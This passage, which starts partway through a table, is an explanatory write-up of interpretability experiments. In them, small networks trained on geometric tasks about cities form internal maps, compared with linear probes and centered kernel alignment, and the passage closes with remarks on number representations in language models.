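| Triangle area | The area between three cities | Arcs |
| Angle | The angle formed by three cities | A two-dimensional sheet |
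| Compass | Which of eight directions leads from one city to another | Separate clusters |
| Inside | Whether a city lies within the outline of a group | A diffuse cloud |
| Perimeter | The length of a route around several cities | Often a sheet |
| Crossing | Whether two lines between cities cross | Not learned |

Despite these differences, linear probes recovered the cities' coordinates with an R² close to 1 for every task except crossing. Comparing language models by their probe scores alone can therefore miss differences like these.

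To compare the arrangements themselves, Park used centered kernel alignment. For each network, X is a table with one row per city, containing that city's vector. The product K = XXᵀ holds the dot product of every pair of cities, and L is the equivalent for the second network. After centering both,

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ · ‖L‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries. A score of 1 means the two patterns of similarity are identical, apart from overall scale. Gröger and colleagues showed that wide networks can score highly by chance, but with about 4,500 cities and 256 values per city, unrelated random vectors would score only about 0.05.

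Among the tasks that networks could learn alone, average similarity scores between tasks were as low as 0.48, and the distance task was the least similar to the others. Networks trained on the same task from different seeds also varied considerably.

Training on two tasks made the networks much more alike. The average similarity score for every combination of task pairs was above 0.84, even when the two pairs had no task in common. For example, a network trained on distance and triangle area resembled one trained on inside and perimeter. In the later layers, networks with no shared tasks averaged about 0.85, whether they were trained on two tasks or three. Differences between seeds also shrank. No network learned crossing alone, but networks could learn it alongside any other task. In a network trained on all seven tasks, the first two principal components looked like a world map without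 any probe.

Park presents this as partial support for an idea from Huh and colleagues, who suggested that fewer representations can handle many tasks than can handle one. The result could also reflect more varied data. Each task had a million training examples, and every network was trained on 42 million rows in total, so networks trained on two tasks had twice as many different examples, each repeated half as often. Training a network on 2 million different examples of a single task would show how much this matters.

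### Adding cities to a finished map

Park then tested whether a network with a good map would use it for new places. Park took the network trained on all seven tasks and trained it further on some of the original data and one type of problem about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, which Park calls Atlantis. If the network placed the new cities on its existing map, it should have been able to answer the other types of problem about them too.

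Training on angle problems improved the network's performance on all the tasks, but after training on distance problems, it could use the new cities only for distance. The similarity scores from the single-task networks partly predicted which tasks helped which. Tasks that had produced similar geometries in separate networks tended to help each other, even though this network had learned all seven together.

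Adding distance problems could even make results worse. Park trained the network on each of the 21 possible pairs of tasks, expecting each pair to work at least as well as the better of its two tasks alone. Pairs that included distance often fell short. In those cases, a probe trained on ordinary cities placed the Atlantis cities with errors nearly ten times as large as for pairs without distance.

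When Park included the Atlantis cities from the start of training, the network placed them as accurately as any others, so their location wasn't the problem. A network twice as wide had the same difficulty with distance problems. The cause is unknown, but the failure shows that later training won't necessarily extend a shared map that a network has already learned.

### When a task fixes the geometry

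The addition and city experiments suggest that a task determines the geometry when a network has few workable ways to solve it. Single-token addition allows several solutions, and the embeddings vary from run to run. When longer numbers are split into chunks, the network has to handle wraparound, and both optimizers lead to the same periods. Similarly, an arrangement of cities that works for distances may not work well for angles, so a network that has to solve both has fewer options.

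The geometry a task produces probably depends on which calculations a network can easily learn to perform on its vectors, and that depends on the network's design as well as the task. The amount of information in the task doesn't seem to explain the geometry. Distances between all the cities determine the whole map, except for its position, orientation and whether it is a mirror image, yet training on distance gave the least typical geometry. Ordinary sums up to 999 also determine the order of the numbers completely, while sums modulo 113 leave 112 equally good ways to label them. Even so, single-token addition failed to produce a consistent geometry.

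### What doesn't carry over to text

During training, these networks received exact answers millions of times, for only one or a few types of problem. A language model's training text contains sums only occasionally and seldom gives the angle formed by three cities. The experiments show that training on a task can produce these geometries without text, but not that tasks produced them in released models.

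Arithmetic can't be the only source of these representations in text-trained networks. The Transformer that was given only one number token at a time could not learn addition from its training text, but a linear probe on its embeddings identified last digits well above chance.

The pattern of peaks also suggests an influence beyond modular sums. Multiplying every number by 3 preserves the table for addition modulo 1,000 but turns a wave of period 10 into one of period 3.33, so sums of the last chunk give no reason for one period to appear rather than the other. GPT-2 XL has a peak at 10 and none at 3.33. The difference must come from elsewhere, such as the text or calculations in which the size of a number matters.

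Park's results are harder to extend to language models because all the networks were small and had the same basic design. The artificial map was also flat, and its cities had no languages, currencies or histories for a network to associate with them. Scores in the later layers stopped rising after two tasks, so they give no reason to expect language models' maps to agree perfectly, even though these models learn to do far more than three things with place names.

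Researchers could combine the two kinds of training by adding sums in base 15 to ordinary text. The text would favour periods 2, 5 and 10, while the sums would favour 3, 5 and 15. Varying the number of sums would show how much arithmetic is needed to change the geometry a model learns from text.
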